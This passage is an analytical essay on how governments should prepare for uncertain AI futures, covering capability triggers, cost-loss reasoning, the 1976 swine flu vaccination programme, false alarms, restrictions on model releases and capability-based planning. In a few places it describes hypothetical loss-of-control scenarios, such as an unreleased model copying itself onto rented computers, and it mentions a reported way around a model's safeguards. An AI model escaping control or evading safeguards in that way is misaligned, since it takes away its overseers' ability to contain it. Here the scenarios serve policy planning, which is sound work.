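A stronger objection is that Narayanan and Kapoor's advice depends on their own forecast. They see no need to look further ahead because they reject scenarios in which AI suddenly takes off. Someone who gives such a scenario a 10 per cent chance can't count on a long, calm period to prepare for the next stage, and needs to compare the costs of acting now and later, as in the worked example.

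### Triggers and if-then commitments

A government can decide now what evidence would make it act, instead of choosing between acting now and waiting. A trigger is an observation that sets off an action, with both agreed in advance. Some leading AI developers have voluntarily adopted triggers called if-then commitments. Mengesha and colleagues explain that the "if" is a threshold for a dangerous capability and the "then" is a specific safety, security or governance measure. Developers can make these commitments without predicting when an AI system will cross the threshold.

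A government worried about AI-assisted attacks on hospitals could set up a trigger as follows:

1. Identify the dangerous capability, such as breaking into a hospital network without human help.
2. Choose a test of that capability and the result that will count as crossing the threshold.
3. Decide what will happen if a model crosses it, who will act and what legal powers they will use.
4. Pay for the response and rehearse it.
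5. Test each new model, preferably before its release.
6. If a model crosses the threshold, carry out the response.

The threshold must be low enough to leave time for the response. If hospitals need a year to install new defences, the government has to act on a result that comes at least a year before AI systems become dangerous. The systems may still look harmless then, so the people who agreed to the threshold may be tempted to ignore it.

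People may also disagree about where the threshold lies or whether a model has crossed it. Mengesha and colleagues note that such disputes have blocked coordinated action in climate negotiations, and that AI developers have published substantially different thresholds. Sarma and colleagues write that AI systems have passed professional examinations and mastered tests whose designers expected them to stay difficult for years, but that no single milestone changed policy dramatically.

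For this reason, Sarma and colleagues advise against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. They prefer triggers that prompt officials to reassess their plans, such as an AI system independently completing software projects that take several weeks, or AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

Reassessment lets officials account for unforeseen circumstances, but it also gives them a chance to postpone action again. A reasonable compromise is to make cheap and reversible responses, such as warning hospitals or releasing emergency funds, automatic and to require a new decision for expensive or restrictive ones.

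Even an agreed threshold is useless if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it. Mengesha and colleagues find no reliable way to check this for the thresholds developers have published. Test scores can mislead, because a model may have seen the questions during training. Sarma and colleagues cite research on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options 57 per cent of the time. The best evidence of how far AI is automating AI research is in the private records of the companies doing it.

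Companies may also break their commitments. Mengesha and colleagues warn that pressure to keep up with rivals tends to overcome voluntary restraint unless someone verifies and enforces the commitment. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for falling short of its own standards, but that restraint was voluntary.

Even when a trigger works perfectly, a government may be unable to respond. In the vast majority of the cases that Mengesha and colleagues assessed, a government could not use the capability it needed in time unless it had prepared beforehand. The same is true in economic policy. Sarma and colleagues think governments can wait for signs of job losses before expanding support for workers, but must set up that support in advance. Retraining programmes, more generous unemployment insurance and benefits that workers can take from job to job need years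 of legislation and administration. This preparation corresponds to the payment of 1 in the worked example, and waiting for a signal is much less effective without it.

### Preparations that may not be ready in time

In their April 2026 review of AGI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues note that some leaders of AI companies expect human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. If those leaders are right, many of the preparations the review describes may not be ready in time, even if work on them starts today. Sarma and colleagues conclude that governments should begin immediately and give priority to whatever they can do quickly. They also want officials to track several indicators in real time, because annual assessments would be too slow.

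The earliest forecasts are not certain to be right, so a doubter can't dismiss a slow programme on the grounds that it is already too late to start. *Broad Timelines* gives about a one-in-five chance of AI transforming society within five years, so a programme that takes five years has about a four-in-five chance of being ready in time. If it would be useless when late, its break-even probability rises by only a quarter, for example from 8 to 10 per cent.

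The same programme looks much worse on the forecast of Lifland and colleagues, who expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers slow down. Anyone who accepts that forecast should spend most of the money on measures that take months. In his November 2026 debate with Kokotajlo, Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. Someone who shares that estimate could wait several years before starting a five-year programme and still have a good chance of finishing in time. But Erdil also saw about a one-in-five chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029, when a five-year programme begun today would still be unfinished.

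## What preparation costs when the scenario does not arrive

To be useful, a programme has to start before anyone is sure it is needed, so some programmes will harm people while preparing for a scenario that never arrives. This is the doubter's strongest argument, because it applies even if we accept the cost-loss rule. Under that rule, we should prepare when p, the probability of the scenario, is above C/(eL), and C should include any harm that preparing does as well as the money spent.

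The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that false alarms about catastrophes can themselves be catastrophic. Fears of a nonexistent "missile gap" with the Soviet Union set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s. In 2003 the United States justified invading Iraq by the possibility that Saddam Hussein was developing nuclear weapons. Pinker adds that the great powers refuse to rule out using nuclear weapons first, partly because they want to keep them for other supposed threats, such as bioterrorism.

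In cases like these, the size of the danger doesn't strengthen the case for acting. Suppose a measure removes a tenth of the expected loss from one disaster but adds one percentage point to the chance of another that is just as bad. The measure does more harm than good unless the first disaster is more than 10 per cent likely, however large the loss. An arms race or a war could plausibly add that much risk, but a stockpile of masks couldn't.

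### The swine flu programme of 1976

In February 1976, scientists at the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the American public health agency, identified a new influenza virus in recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. It resembled the virus of the 1918 pandemic. Blood tests showed that it had spread from person to person and infected more than 200 recruits, but investigators found no cases in the surrounding communities. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) describes what happened next. David Sencer was the director of the CDC and Donald Millar ran the vaccination programme, so they knew the facts well but had a reason to defend their decisions.

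The government's vaccine advisers met on 10 March. Nobody under 50 had antibodies to the virus, and for once there was time to make a vaccine before the next flu season. But manufacturers grew flu vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs, and they had just finished the year's supply. Normally they would now have slaughtered the roosters, and they could not then have resumed production for several months. The advisers recommended offering the vaccine to the whole population, though one adviser wanted to stockpile it instead.

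A memo to the health secretary argued that the government could "tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". This comparison leaves out the chance that the vaccine would injure people. President Ford announced the programme at a press conference with Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, who had developed the polio vaccines, and Congress funded its $137 million budget.

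The manufacturers then refused to release the vaccine unless the government protected them against injury claims. In January, before the outbreak, the CDC had proposed a law to compensate people harmed by recommended vaccines, but an official had sent it back with the note "This is not a problem." The government gave in, and Sencer and Millar think the public concluded from this that something was wrong with the vaccine.

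The programme vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks. Doctors then found cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome among them. The syndrome weakens the muscles over several days and can leave patients unable to breathe without a machine. *Lighting Strikes Twice*, a medical article on the syndrome, gives the extra risk in 1976 as one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, which comes to about 450 cases. Meanwhile there was no sign that swine flu was spreading. Officials suspended the programme on 16 December, and the epidemic never came. In February the new health secretary dismissed Sencer.

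Sencer and Millar still think it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake, and they point out that the direct cost was tiny compared with that of a pandemic. Even counting the injuries, the plan was defensible at first. Suppose a pandemic would kill 1 person in 2,000 and the vaccine would prevent 60 per cent of those deaths. If we count every case of Guillain-Barré syndrome as a death, which overstates the harm, vaccination would prevent more deaths than it caused whenever a pandemic was more than about 3.3 per cent likely. An official could reasonably have put the chance higher than that in March. By the autumn, when vaccination began, the virus had not spread beyond the base in more than six months, and the chance was surely much lower.

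Nobody could make this calculation in 1976, because nobody knew the risk. A trial with 10,000 volunteers would have had about a one-in-ten chance of including even one extra case. Officials who plan to treat tens of millions of healthy people should therefore allow for harms too rare for a trial to detect.

The adviser who wanted a stockpile recognised that making a vaccine and giving it are separate decisions. A better programme could have required more evidence at each step.

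| Step | Loss if no epidemic follows | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a compensation law | Very little | A general need for vaccines |
| Keep the roosters and make the vaccine | Money | Spread among recruits at one base |
| Vaccinate people at high risk | Some rare injuries | A few cases elsewhere |
| Vaccinate everyone | Hundreds of injuries | Sustained spread between communities |

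Officials objected to waiting for the virus to spread because they feared it would then move faster than any vaccination campaign. The objection is serious, since ten weeks of vaccination reached only about a fifth of Americans. If the pandemic had come, some people would have died because of the wait. Sending the vaccine to the states in advance would have shortened the delay without injuring anyone.

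The better programme would also have kept the monitoring, which detected the new virus within weeks and, later, the injuries. It would have left out the president's press conference. Sencer and Millar concede that a programme is harder to change or stop once it becomes a presidential initiative.

### Whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings

Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak* quotes the view that the programme "triggered an enduring public backlash against flu vaccination". If so, the false alarm also weakened preparation for later epidemics. But public attitudes over decades are hard to trace to one episode. Tornado warnings provide better data, because American forecasters issue many of them and about 75 per cent are false alarms.

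In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared parts of the United States by the share of tornado warnings that had been false. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people where that share was higher. An increase of one standard deviation in the share raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent.

A later study, *Cry Wolf Effect*, used four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found no such effect. The actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether residents took shelter, and people overestimated how accurate the warnings were. Neither study settles the matter, because survey respondents may exaggerate how sensibly they behave, and casualty figures cannot show whether the victims had ignored a warning.

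A cautious planner should assume that false alarms do some damage to trust and include it in C. Take the programme that costs $1 billion and would remove a tenth of a $1 trillion loss. Suppose a false alarm would make the response to the next scenario 10 per cent less effective, and the next programme is expected to save $2 billion. The lost trust then costs about $200 million, which raises the break-even probability from 1 per cent to about 1.2 per cent, rarely enough to change the decision. The damage would matter more for a programme that asks the whole public to do something, as in 1976, than for one that trains hospital staff.

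### Fatalism

Pinker thinks the greatest danger of predicting doom is that people will believe it and see no reason to sacrifice anything to reduce the risk. He cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century also agreed that the outlook was so bleak that people had to focus on themselves and their loved ones.

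This is weak evidence for his claim. The figure covers only the pessimists, so it can't show whether they were more likely to agree than other people. Even if they were, pessimism might not be the cause, since people who already care mostly about their own families may be more likely to think the world is in decline. Someone could also agree with the statement and still support preparation, for example by voting for flood defences while looking after their own family.

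A milder claim has better support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction from AI have not produced sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about their own deaths. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found support for talking instead about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. But warnings can fail to move people without making them give up.

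Pinker's own examples also count against him. He praises the world for dealing with the ozone hole and for cutting nuclear arsenals by 85 per cent, and people had heard frightening warnings about both. He wants people to rank threats and work on the real ones, though he compares the fear that AI will annihilate humanity to the year 2000 panic. His argument is a good reason to describe remedies along with dangers, but not a reason to go without the remedies. A health ministry, for example, can store vaccine without issuing apocalyptic warnings.

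### Distraction from present harms

Pinker also worries that exotic scenarios draw attention away from familiar threats, and many critics say the same about AI. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this idea in three online experiments with 10,800 people. All participants were American, except in the second experiment, where half were British. One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep differences in style from affecting the results. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were and how much they would matter.

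The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people in every group considered more likely than existential ones. The second experiment found a possible distraction effect, in which people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This result was just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it.

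The paper's title therefore slightly overstates the findings, but the experiments are good evidence that reading about one danger doesn't make people forget another. They provide little evidence about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that they leave open how existential warnings affect funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. A legislature with time for only one AI bill might still choose one that addresses the less important danger.

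*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms by creating hype and investment. It suggests a simpler explanation, in which ChatGPT attracted the investment and the resulting progress made people worry. It accepts that technology executives could distract from present harms by resisting regulation while calling for self-regulation. A doubter can fairly object to that lobbying and still support preparation.

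### The case against extraordinary intervention

Restrictions on a technology do harm in a more direct way. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan call a government intervention extraordinary to the extent that it meets three criteria:

1. It is precautionary, restricting people because of harm that has not yet happened.
2. It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as the makers of a tool that criminals might misuse.
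3. It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration.

They don't rule out such measures. But the more of these criteria a measure meets, the stronger the justification they want for it, and they want a stronger one still if there is a less restrictive alternative, such as making society more resilient.

Their main historical argument is about the 1990s. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to publish any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that passed applied only to people who knowingly aided a crime. The government also tried to restrict encryption, software that scrambles messages so that outsiders can't read them, because criminals could use it. It imposed export controls, proposed giving itself secret access to encrypted messages, and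 opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released encryption software. Courts and later officials undid most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

These cases show that governments can badly misjudge the downsides of a restriction. But they are hand-picked, and Kapoor and Narayanan mention an opposing case, in which terrorists' use of dynamite led Americans to accept much wider FBI surveillance. To know how often restrictions turn out to be mistakes, we would also have to count the ones people were glad to keep.

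The comparison with nuclear weapons is more persuasive. Limiting their spread was enormously expensive, but it partly worked because the materials for a bomb are scarce. AI has no such physical bottleneck. Researchers everywhere know the main techniques, and Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. To keep dangerous abilities from spreading, a government would have to license new models and restrict open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. They think it would have to extend its controls to each new technology with both good and harmful uses.

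Such a policy also relies on a single chokepoint. If someone found a much cheaper way to train models, the controls could fail all at once. Kapoor and Narayanan compare this to a dam breaking, and say the damage would be greater if society had relied on the dam instead of building other defences.

Thompson thinks AI's dangers justify "extraordinary regulations" that would stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. He argues that past technologies are a poor guide because AI can gain abilities its developers did not expect. Cars changed the world, he writes, but they "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". This unpredictability is a good reason to test models before release, but it helps less in deciding what to prohibit. Kapoor and Narayanan reasonably ask people who want restrictions to say where they would stop.

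There are two better replies to Kapoor and Narayanan. The first is that a delay of a few months can help a lot if defenders use it. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. If attackers' skill doubles every four months, a four-month delay halves the skill of the attackers a hospital faces at any given time. The second is that they compare restrictions as governments would actually carry them out with resilience as it ought to be. They admit that the federal government has done little to build resilience, because that requires passing laws, finding money and coordinating many agencies. A country that won't do those things has to compare restriction with having few defences at all. But this is an argument for restrictions that delay attackers, and it works only if somebody is using the delay to build the defences.

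### American controls on AI releases in 2026

On 2 June, President Trump signed an order inviting AI companies to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The order includes a statement that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

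Ten days later, the Commerce Department issued the export-control directive that made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It denied access only to foreign nationals, but these included people living in the United States and some of Anthropic's own employees, so the company switched the models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive gave no details of the danger. Officials had described a way around Fable's safeguards that essentially involved asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said this had revealed only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. The company had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but the Brennan Center also calls the government's concerns "vaguely specified".

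The directive meets all three of Kapoor and Narayanan's criteria. It responded to an expected harm, it restricted a company and its customers instead of attackers, and officials issued it before they could have set up the testing process in the president's order. The controls were also brief. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the government lifted them on 30 June after a review.

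Its influence lasted longer. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company as saying that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default". The government allowed a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that a voluntary scheme stops being voluntary once companies have seen what happens to one that displeases the government.

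Only a few people know the rules. The administration completed its framework for testing AI models in August but did not publish it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that by November the administration was refusing to hand over key documents, despite an agreement that followed a lawsuit. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said in June that even the administration did not seem to know what a company had to do to get approval.

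Secret rules favour large companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government largely excluded open-source developers from its preview of the framework. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* notes that the president's order never defines the "trusted partners" who may use new models early, so officials can reward their friends. The Center for American Progress imagines one political party getting a new model before an election while the other waits.

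Officials may already have misused their power. Anthropic had been fighting the Defense Department over military uses of its models, and some critics suspect that the June directive was a punishment. Allies of the administration deny it. The public can't tell who is right, because it hasn't seen the evidence.

The government had some reason to act. Advanced models' hacking skills are a real danger, as the UK AI Security Institute's December tests confirmed, and losing a product for 18 days is a small loss if the threat is serious. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action may have been legitimate. But if other public models could find the same flaws, as Anthropic said, switching off two models removed almost none of the danger. In that case, e in the cost-loss rule was close to zero, and even a high probability of attack would not have justified the directive.

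Most of these faults come from secrecy and unlimited discretion, which a law could reduce. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a clear and transparent process set out in law. The Center for American Progress wants a power to restrict models temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

### How much evidence a measure needs

A measure should have stronger evidence behind it the more it costs, the more it coerces people and the harder it is to undo. The cost-loss rule already requires this for cost, since a higher C raises the break-even probability. Coercion adds to C because the people who bear the burden have not agreed to it and officials may use their new powers for other purposes. The harm from a measure that can't be undone continues after people discover the mistake, as the injuries of 1976 did.

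Suppose again that an upheaval would cost $1 trillion. A permanent ban that costs $200 billion in lost benefits and prevents half the loss breaks even at a 40 per cent probability of upheaval. A three-month halt that costs $5 billion and prevents a tenth of the loss breaks even at 5 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for the $1 billion programme. A restriction with an expiry date can therefore be justified on weaker evidence, provided that officials let it expire.

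An advocate of strong measures could object that by the time the evidence is good enough to justify a ban, it may be too late to impose one. The rule partly allows for this, because a larger loss lowers the threshold. If the upheaval would cost $10 trillion, the same ban breaks even at 4 per cent. A legislature can also pass the law in advance and leave the power unused until the evidence arrives. Some actions a ban would prevent are irreversible. Once a company has published an open-weight model, it can't get back the copies, so a short delay before publication needs less evidence than a ban on a product the company could withdraw later.

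A doubter who puts the chance of the $1 trillion upheaval at 2 per cent should oppose both the ban and the three-month halt, but should still pay for the $1 billion programme unless the money would do more good elsewhere.

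## Preparation that doubters and believers can both accept

A doubter who is willing to spend $1 billion still has to decide what to buy. A plan for one predicted danger may be useless against another, as Britain found when it faced COVID-19 after planning for influenza. The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought societies should rely less on predicting dangers and more on a general ability to recover from them.

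### Anticipation and resilience

Wildavsky called these two strategies anticipation and resilience. Anticipation means predicting and preventing particular dangers before they do damage. Resilience is the capacity to cope with unexpected dangers after they appear. Reason's *Resilience vs. Anticipation* (2007) gives an example from Wildavsky's 1988 book, in which banning certain drugs is anticipation and an innovative biomedical industry provides resilience.

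Wildavsky and Wildavsky explain in *Risk and Safety* that anticipation works only if people know what harm is coming, how likely it is and how to prevent it without making matters worse. Resilience requires less foresight, but it needs resources that people can turn to many uses, such as wealth, knowledge, energy and capable organisations. Economic growth supplies many of these. *Risk and Safety* cites an estimate that a 15 per cent rise in income makes a 45-year-old factory worker safer by about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace.

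Economic growth helps a country cope with a shock only if somebody can apply the added resources to the problem in time. Britain was rich in 2020, but it lacked a Covid testing system that could expand quickly. Even doubters who think growth is the best preparation therefore have reason to prepare in other ways before a shock.

Days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, Wildavsky (1979) conceded in *Trial Without Error* that relying on resilience alone would overload people's ability to respond. He proposed guarding against only the most likely or most dangerous harms and dealing with the rest as they came. In energy policy, this meant using a variety of sources, and he would have limited nuclear power if it had threatened to dominate the industry. He objected to trying to prevent every conceivable harm because a society that did so would have few resources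 left to deal with any it had missed.

Resilience depends on recovering from harm and learning from it, so it fails when recovery is impossible. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) accepted that when a slight error could spread into a catastrophe, people must anticipate the difficulties "from which we could not recover". The publisher's summary of Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* says that resilience is usually better, but that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm.

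Recovery can also be too slow. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* cites road safety as a success, because deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. Seat belts, airbags, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving helped. But this took most of a century, and such slow learning was tolerable only because each crash killed few people. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if AI compressed a century of technological progress into a decade, learning by trial and error over human lifetimes would no longer work.

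There is a good case for anticipating a short list of irreversible harms and relying mainly on resilience for the rest. Doubters and believers disagree about which harms belong on that list, but they agree much more about resilience.

### Policies that do not depend on the forecast

In their original Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor sort policies for resilience to AI into four groups.

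| Purpose | Example | Their judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the foundations of democracy | Support a free press | No-regret |
| Build the knowledge and skills that defences require | Bring technical experts into government | No-regret |
| Defend against particular AI risks | Set up early-warning systems | No-regret |
| Spread AI, and control over it, widely | Release open-weight models | Useful if AI is an ordinary technology, possibly harmful if it becomes superintelligent |

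Narayanan and Kapoor call a policy "no-regret" if it will help whatever happens to AI. A free press is useful in many kinds of crisis, including ones unrelated to technology. Government experts would be useful even if Narayanan and Kapoor were wrong about AI, because someone would have to notice the mistake and respond.

Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, MacAskill and Moorhouse think an explosion in AI's abilities is more likely than not this century and may well begin within a decade. Yet many of the recommendations in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* are similar to Narayanan and Kapoor's. MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to pay more for experts in AI policy and information security, train civil servants to use AI, and make it harder for a small group to seize power. They also want AI tools that check claims and help officials make decisions. They want officials who can keep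 up with explosive change, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor want officials who can manage more familiar harms, but the same well-trained officials could do either job.

Other items on MacAskill and Moorhouse's list are harder for a doubter to accept, such as early work on legal rights for digital minds and on who may claim resources in space. Someone who expects AI to remain a tool has little reason to prioritize either, though funding a few researchers would not cost much.

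Some doubters and believers have written down what they agree on. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk with three *AI 2027* authors and Nicholas Carlini, who wrote the first draft. It grew out of a two-day workshop where participants looked for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. All six writers want AI developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test the systems, and the law to protect whistleblowers better. They also agree that governments need more technical expertise and that current AI systems should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons.

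Their shared policies have held up better than their shared forecast. All of them thought that "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can at least as well, would probably not arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* team thought this only slightly more likely than not. A year later, Lifland and colleagues expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. None of the policies depended on the later date, so the new forecast is a reason to adopt them sooner.

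### Open models and wide access

Doubters and believers disagree, however, about policies that spread AI widely. Narayanan and Kapoor favour these policies partly because relying on a few models is dangerous. If thousands of products use the same model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all, much as the worms of the 2000s spread through computers running Microsoft Windows. Wide access also gives more defenders the tools they need. But if AI becomes hard to control, the same policies would give more people access to dangerous systems and make those systems harder to shut down.

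Suppose that releasing an open-weight model would prevent a loss of 10 if AI remains an ordinary technology, but would add a loss of 90 if AI becomes hard to control. The release is worthwhile only if the chance of AI becoming hard to control is below 10 per cent. Even if they share the same values, a doubter who puts that chance at 2 per cent should support the release, and a believer who puts it at 30 per cent should oppose it.

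Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing such policies cautiously while preparing to change course. This makes sense for competition policy and for dividing oversight among several regulators, because a government can reverse either. It doesn't work for open-weight models, which nobody can recall once they are published. A company can still give many people access to a model while keeping it on its own servers.

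Some believers in an upheaval also favor openness over restriction. MacAskill and Moorhouse want many people and countries to have access to the most advanced AI, because they fear what a small group could do with exclusive control. They would withhold only specific dangerous knowledge, such as how to design a bioweapon.

The deeper disagreement is about whether safeguards outside the AI will continue to work. In the Asterisk statement, Narayanan and Kapoor say that these safeguards will help manage AI even if alignment remains imperfect. The *AI 2027* team agrees for weaker systems but expects the safeguards to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so it considers solving alignment extremely important. The AI Futures Project had earlier predicted that AI would begin improving itself within two to ten years and eventually overcome the limits on which Narayanan and Kapoor's argument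 depends. The two sides can therefore agree on a list of basic measures and still disagree about a pause.

### Planning by capability

Governments can also plan without first settling how likely each scenario is. National risk registers usually rank dangers by likelihood and impact. In capability-based planning, which defence ministries already use, planners start from a wide range of scenarios and work out what a government would have to be able to do in each. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an unreleased AI model that copies itself onto rented computers. Without knowing how likely this is, officials can ask who would detect it, which agency would take charge and what law would let them shut the model down.

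In August 2026 they published a pilot of this method for AI. They began with four types of crisis and chose three yes-or-no questions for each, so that every combination of answers described a different scenario.

| Type of crisis | Questions that distinguish the scenarios |
|---|---|
| People lose control of AI | Do only a few actors have the AI? Is the harm tangible? Has the AI improved itself? |
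| Power becomes concentrated | Does anyone intend this? Do they have the authority to use AI this way? Does the AI act without human approval? |
| AI contributes to a biological disaster | Does anyone intend this? Do they have the authority to use AI this way? Do only a few actors have the AI? |
| AI contributes to a cyber crisis | Does anyone intend this? Do only a few actors have the AI? Does the AI act without human approval? |

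Three questions give eight combinations, so a full set would contain 32 scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues give the total as 28 in one place and 29 in another. They chose this method to avoid the bias of hand-picked lists. American emergency planners, for example, once based their list of capabilities on 15 scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism.

The team then listed 65 capabilities, each combining an action with a target, such as containing an AI system that is already in use. For each capability and scenario, they asked:

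1. Does the scenario call for this capability?
2. Could a competent government use it in time without having prepared?
3. Would the response fail without it?
4. On a three-point scale, how well would it work?
5. On a three-point scale, how much harm would using it do?

A government can apply different decision rules to the same ratings, depending on what it cares about.

| Rule | A capability counts in a scenario if |
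|---|---|
| No-regret | It works at least partly and does no severe harm |
| Decisive only | It changes the course of the crisis and does no severe harm |
| Do no harm | It works at least partly and costs only money and effort |
| No substitute | It works at least partly and the response would fail without it |
| Worst case | It meets the "no substitute" rule in a scenario that threatens humanity's existence |

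Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under almost every rule. The exception was the "decisive only" rule, which mobilising institutions satisfied in 4 per cent of scenarios. Containing AI systems already in use did best on that rule, at 32 per cent. Coordination seems to help in many crises but is rarely enough to end one.

If this pattern holds, a government could start improving coordination before deciding how cautious to be. Mengesha and colleagues suggest two steps that require few resources: choosing a lead institution for each type of crisis, and checking that officials have working contacts with AI companies, suppliers and foreign regulators.

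The evidence for the ranking is thin. The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, so it puts little weight on the exact order. Four of the five rules also set the same minimum for how well a capability must work, so some agreement between them was inevitable, and the one rule with a higher minimum gave a different answer.

The method also doesn't fully avoid judgements about probability. It counts every scenario equally, so the choice of scenarios affects the result, much as adding an option can change a minimax-regret decision. For example, a capability needed in all eight cyber scenarios and no others would be needed in 25 per cent of a full set. If the planners added eight more cyber scenarios that also required it, its share would rise to 40 per cent, even though nothing in the world had changed.

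A doubter could object that the scenarios assume rapid progress. The British government has described five possible worlds for AI in 2030, and Mengesha and colleagues found that every scenario in their library fits at least two of them. But only about 14 per cent fit the world called "Slow Burn". Someone who confidently expects that world has much less reason to build the full list of capabilities, but could still support naming a lead institution because it costs so little.

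### What "no-regret" measures cost

The pilot's "no-regret" rule is looser than its name suggests, because it allows side effects that the raters called "significant" as long as they were not severe. Narayanan and Kapoor also use the term loosely, since a policy can help in every future and still cost more than it is worth. A measure is no-regret only if people would be glad they paid for it even if the scenario never happened.

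The cost-loss rule can include this. Let b be the value of the benefits that a preparation brings whether or not the scenario arrives. The preparation is worth its cost when

b + peL > C, or equivalently when p > (C − b)/(eL).

The $1 billion programme that removes a tenth of a $1 trillion loss breaks even if the probability of that loss is 1 per cent. If the programme also brings $800 million of everyday benefits, for example by protecting hospitals from ordinary criminals, it breaks even at 0.2 per cent. If those benefits reach $1 billion, it covers its cost even at a probability of zero.

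Securing hospital networks may be worthwhile even if no upheaval comes, because criminals already attack them. A plan for shutting down an escaped AI model probably isn't, since it would have few other uses. The plan may still be worth making, but its supporters have to argue that it is likely enough to be needed. MacAskill and Moorhouse claim only that much preparation is "low-cost when it is not needed", which is easier to defend than the claim that it is worthwhile either way.

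Some measures also help attackers. Software that finds flaws in a hospital's network can be used to fix them or exploit them, and *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* acknowledges that it is unclear whether attackers or defenders will gain more from such capabilities. Measures further from the technology are often safer because they don't give criminals better tools. Against AI-written emails that trick people into revealing their passwords, the same article suggests enforcing fraud laws, improving spam filters and compensating victims.

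Research into weaknesses creates a similar problem. In their 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan propose asking trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, so that governments can find gaps in their defences. If the findings leaked, they would be valuable to a terrorist. Mengesha and colleagues admit that a register of missing government capabilities would show where the state is weak, but they think the benefits are greater, because they used published scenarios and an enemy could work out the gaps anyway. That reasoning is fair for their pilot, which didn't examine any particular country's defences. A full audit of a real government would reveal more, so officials should keep parts of it secret.

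### Why accepted measures go unfunded

In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan could find no concrete US federal action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers. They suspect that this is partly because resilience requires so many people to cooperate. The federal government must act, but hospitals, schools and power companies also have to improve their own defences. In the United States, decades of added procedures have given more people the power to block or delay such work.

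A programme that needs many approvals can fail even if each decision-maker is likely to approve it. If ten independent bodies must approve it and each is 90 per cent likely to do so, it has only about a 35 per cent chance of going ahead. Restricting an AI company, by contrast, may require only a decision by the executive branch. Kapoor and Narayanan add that restrictions are morally satisfying because they mainly burden the companies that create the risk. The Commerce Department's directive against Anthropic a month later fits this account well.

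Legislators seem to find it easier to demand reports of AI incidents than to build the capacity to act on them. Mengesha and colleagues note that reporting duties for companies took effect in California in January 2026 and in the European Union in August, and that New York's will follow in January 2027. These laws assume that some public body can trace the cause of an incident, contain it and repair the damage, but nobody has specified what that body must be able to do.

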